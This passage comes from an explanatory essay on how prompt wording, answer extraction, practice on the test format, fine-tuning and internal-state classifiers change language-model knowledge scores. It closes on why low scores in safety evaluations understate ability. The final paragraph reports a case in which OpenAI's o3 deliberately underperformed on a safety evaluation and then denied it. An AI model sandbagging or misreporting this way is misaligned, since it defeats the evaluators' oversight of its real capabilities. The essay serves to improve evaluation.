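Differences between programs can be much smaller. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists two MMLU scores for each of many models. For most models the two scores are within two points of each other, though Mistral 7B's are 60.1% and 56.6%. Small changes can still matter when models have similar scores. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that minor changes to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU altered how models compared with one another.

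### Ranking statements instead of answering

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, removed the question and the list of options altogether. They took 88,910 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets and had a language model turn every option into a statement. For the Volvo question, two of the statements might be "The Volvo B58 is produced by BMW" and "The Volvo B58 is produced by Volvo Buses". For each statement of N tokens they calculated the perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable:

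perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

One method ranked statements by perplexity and counted the lowest as the model's answer. Across 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, accuracy by this method rose only slowly with size, and instruction tuning made little difference. When the researchers instead showed the models the question and options and asked for an answer, accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often did worse when asked than when ranking statements, while large ones did far better. Asking began to give higher accuracy than ranking at a smaller model size for tuned models than for base models.

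A control experiment with 51 models suggests that including the options in the prompt matters more than scoring by probability. When the prompt contained the question and options, results from ranking the answers by probability rose with model size much as results from written answers did. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its probabilities into a choice, and doesn't substantially change the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

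This conclusion fits the evidence that tuning often improves elicitation, but the slow rise for statements doesn't show that large models know little more than small ones. The two best statements usually had almost the same perplexity, so small differences in wording could change which one ranked first and could hide a real increase in knowledge.

### Answers that the grader can't read

Some of the largest effects come from how a model's reply is scored. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested models on four-option questions from Taiwan's national examinations. On one civics subject, a model scored 20.8% when it was given only the question and a program searched its reply for an option letter. The same model scored 93.9% when the prompt included an instruction to finish with the letter in a box and the program read only the box.

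Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 20.8% doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge. The model kept writing after it had answered, and the program picked up stray letters, including a "W". Huang and colleagues attribute the whole gap to how the answers were extracted, but the instruction also changed and may have led the model to answer differently. The result comes from one model and one subject, so it shows how large the effect can be but doesn't establish its typical size.

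In another case, the prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, the first character in a traditional Chinese series used much like A, B, C and D. Mistral-Large-675B copied the example and answered in that series throughout, so the scoring program couldn't read its answers. It scored 58.2%, the lowest of the models tested. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to name the letters A to D, it scored 83.9%, the highest at the time. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost only 17 of its 60,389 responses to the original prompt. Because the error affected the models so unequally, it could easily have been mistaken for a difference in ability.

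More generous marking can also be unfair. Until October 2026, the OpenTWBench leaderboard's scoring program took the boxed letter as the answer if there was one and otherwise searched the whole reply, so it was more lenient with models that followed the required format less often. Correcting this changed 185 of 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points.

Strict marking, by contrast, can miss correct answers that are in the wrong format. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, put its answer in a box in only 32.2% of its replies to the examination questions. It scored 16.5% when only boxed answers counted and 47.9% when a program searched the same replies for answers. Huang and colleagues now publish both scores, along with the share of replies that the program could read.

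Models that reason first can also reach the token limit before they answer. On questions about accounting and audit law, 15.9% of one model's responses contained no readable answer when the limit was 8,192 tokens. Doubling the limit reduced this share only to 14.0% and raised accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. With the higher limit, 130 questions gained a readable answer, but 103 others lost theirs.

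### Facts that fixed questions never ask about

All these procedures start with chosen questions. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) point out in *Beyond Questions* that a model may have learned many facts that no test includes. Their benchmark, BeQu, instead prompts a model to list all its knowledge of a subject as short statements. It has 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia, and the researchers used 500 to compare 20 models.

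Another language model checks the tested model's statements for precision and recall. Precision is the share of those statements that Wikipedia or a set of web pages supports. Recall is the share of facts extracted from those sources that the statements cover. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its recall was only 8.9%.

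Recall here depends partly on how many statements a model gives, so a low score doesn't mean that the model lacks most of the facts. The sources provide about 110 facts per subject, while the prompt suggests that five or ten may be enough for a less popular one. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 11 statements per subject at low reasoning effort and 23 at high effort. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, partly because the number of subjects for which it returned an empty list fell from 90 to 15.

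GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that the empty lists for people were refusals, possibly due to safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge.

The wording of an open request also affects the score. Llama 4 Scout's combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.114 to 0.198 when it was first prompted to list relevant kinds of fact and then prompted for each one. BeQu can reveal facts that fixed questions miss, but it records only what a model includes in its answers. It can also treat a true statement as unsupported if the collected sources don't contain it, and the checking model's judgements matched human judgements only about 80% of the time.

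### Practising the form of the test

Fixed tests also let developers prepare models for a particular kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from cheating because the training data need not contain any of the test's questions. Some developers add instruction data to pretraining or rewrite documents as questions and answers. Others choose the pretraining mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these methods acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but the methods make it hard to tell whether a better score reflects more knowledge or more practice with that kind of question.

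They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. To separate the effect of date from that of computation, they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above r. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the mathematics test GSM8K.

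The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point. The older models gained much more from this fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

Changing the form of the questions gave more direct evidence. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models at equal computation.

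| Test | Ranking full answers | Choosing a letter | Choosing a letter after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a clear lead only when they had to choose a letter. If they had led because they knew more, they should also have led when the evaluator ranked full answers. It is also unlikely that they had memorised the test questions, since that would probably have helped under either procedure.

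The effect can make a whole family of models appear to be guessing. All the Pythia models, whose training data probably included few exam questions, scored no better than chance on MMLU. After the same fine-tuning as the other models, their scores rose with training computation in much the same way as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Fine-tuning also lowered the model size at which ability seemed to appear. Among older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia before fine-tuning, and at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia after 64,000 practice examples.

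These findings apply to models that used equal amounts of computation. Newer models often use more, which can let them store more facts. The 56 models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how much of the progress since then comes from practice.

Training data may also contain reworded test questions. *Soft contamination* studies this problem, including cases where such duplicates improve results on other questions of the same kind.

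### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

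Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between benchmarks (τ) from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after. Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, had been among the benchmarks that agreed least with the others. Its average τ rose from 0.23 to 0.74 with fine-tuning, so much of the disagreement seems to have come from differences in how well prepared each model was for that kind of question.

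The new rankings seem to reflect something the models had already learned. Perplexity on recent text, measured before fine-tuning, predicted these rankings well for base models (average τ = 0.78) but much less well for instruction-tuned models (0.51).

Zhang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning every model is expensive, that many new benchmarks have no training data, and that some companies don't let users fine-tune their models easily. They also accept that the method measures a model's potential, which may differ from how well it works as released, so they see it as a complement to ordinary testing.

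Their choice of benchmarks may also have favoured the method. They excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. They also tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning also makes stored facts harder to measure, because it can teach a model new facts and interfere with old ones. Giving models equal training makes comparing them fairer, but a model's score afterwards may not reflect what it knew before.

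### Separating knowledge from the way of asking

An evaluator can reduce these problems by combining several methods, though each has limits. The first step is to give every model the same prompt, but this isn't always fair, as the Chinese placeholder showed. It is usually fairer to give each model the prompt that works best for it, chosen on a separate set of questions. Comparisons of factual recall in base and tuned models need at least this much care. But nobody can try every prompt, and a model may look better only because the evaluator searched harder for a good prompt for it.

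Testing several formats shows how much a score depends on any one of them. Wei and colleagues averaged FLAN's results over all the instruction templates for a dataset, which estimates how well FLAN would do with a typical instruction. The best format is more informative than the average about stored knowledge, because reliably getting a fact from the model in one format is enough to show that the model has it. But a model that guesses separately in five four-option formats will get at least one answer right by luck 76% of the time, so a success should count only if it holds up when repeated.

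Repeated sampling, which pass@k summarises, can bring out answers that a model rarely gives, but additional samples become less useful as their number grows. When Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from Mistral-7B to questions about authors, the last 200 added only 0.3 percentage points to the total probability that the samples covered.

Fine-tuning all models equally helps most when some have had more practice with a format than others. If the test is meant to measure knowledge, the training questions should share no facts with the test questions, as in *Beyond Reasoning*. Even then, the training can change how easily a model recalls facts outside the training questions.

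A classifier can score candidate answers from a model's internal states, without the model having to produce an answer. To train one in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues took questions that the model usually answered correctly, paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the model, and taught the classifier to tell them apart. The table shows how three scoring methods rated answers to the Volvo question for Gemma 2 9B.

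| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

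The probability of writing an answer ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the classifier does so in all eight. The model never wrote the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier could distinguish it from all the wrong answers using the model's internal states.

Over the full set of questions, the classifier found 57% more knowledge than the best of the other methods in Gemma, but only 14% more in Llama. Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the candidates if the model hadn't produced it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Much of the knowledge the classifier detects is therefore hard to use in practice, because someone has to supply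 the right answer first.

The method also requires access to the model's internal states, a set of labelled answers and a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A classifier may also fail on new kinds of question. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that internal signals of truthfulness generalise only across tasks that need similar skills, so a low score could mean that the classifier relied on the wrong signal.

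### Low scores in safety evaluations

None of these methods can establish the most that a model knows. After allowing for lucky guesses and leaked test questions, a score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because it measures only what one procedure brought out. A model with a low score could do much better under another procedure.

This matters for safety evaluations that treat a low score as evidence that a model can't help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon. If the examination questions from Taiwan had been about a dangerous subject, an evaluator who saw the score of 20.8% might have concluded that the model knew nothing useful, even though it scored 93.9% with a different prompt and a different way of reading its answers. The Pythia models' chance-level scores on MMLU would also have been misleading, because a modest amount of training on other questions raised them.

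An evaluator should first check whether a low score comes from unreadable answers, refusals or unfinished reasoning. If it doesn't, the evaluator should try harder to elicit the ability, using several formats, repeated sampling and fine-tuning on related but harmless questions. The effort should at least match what a determined user could manage. For a model with public weights, that includes fine-tuning, which anyone with modest resources can do. If a model is available only through a company's service, users may be limited to prompting and sampling, unless the company offers fine-tuning or the weights leak.

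Even a thorough evaluation depends on the model trying to answer well. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. An evaluator can at most report that particular methods, applied with a stated amount of effort, failed to raise the score above a certain level.
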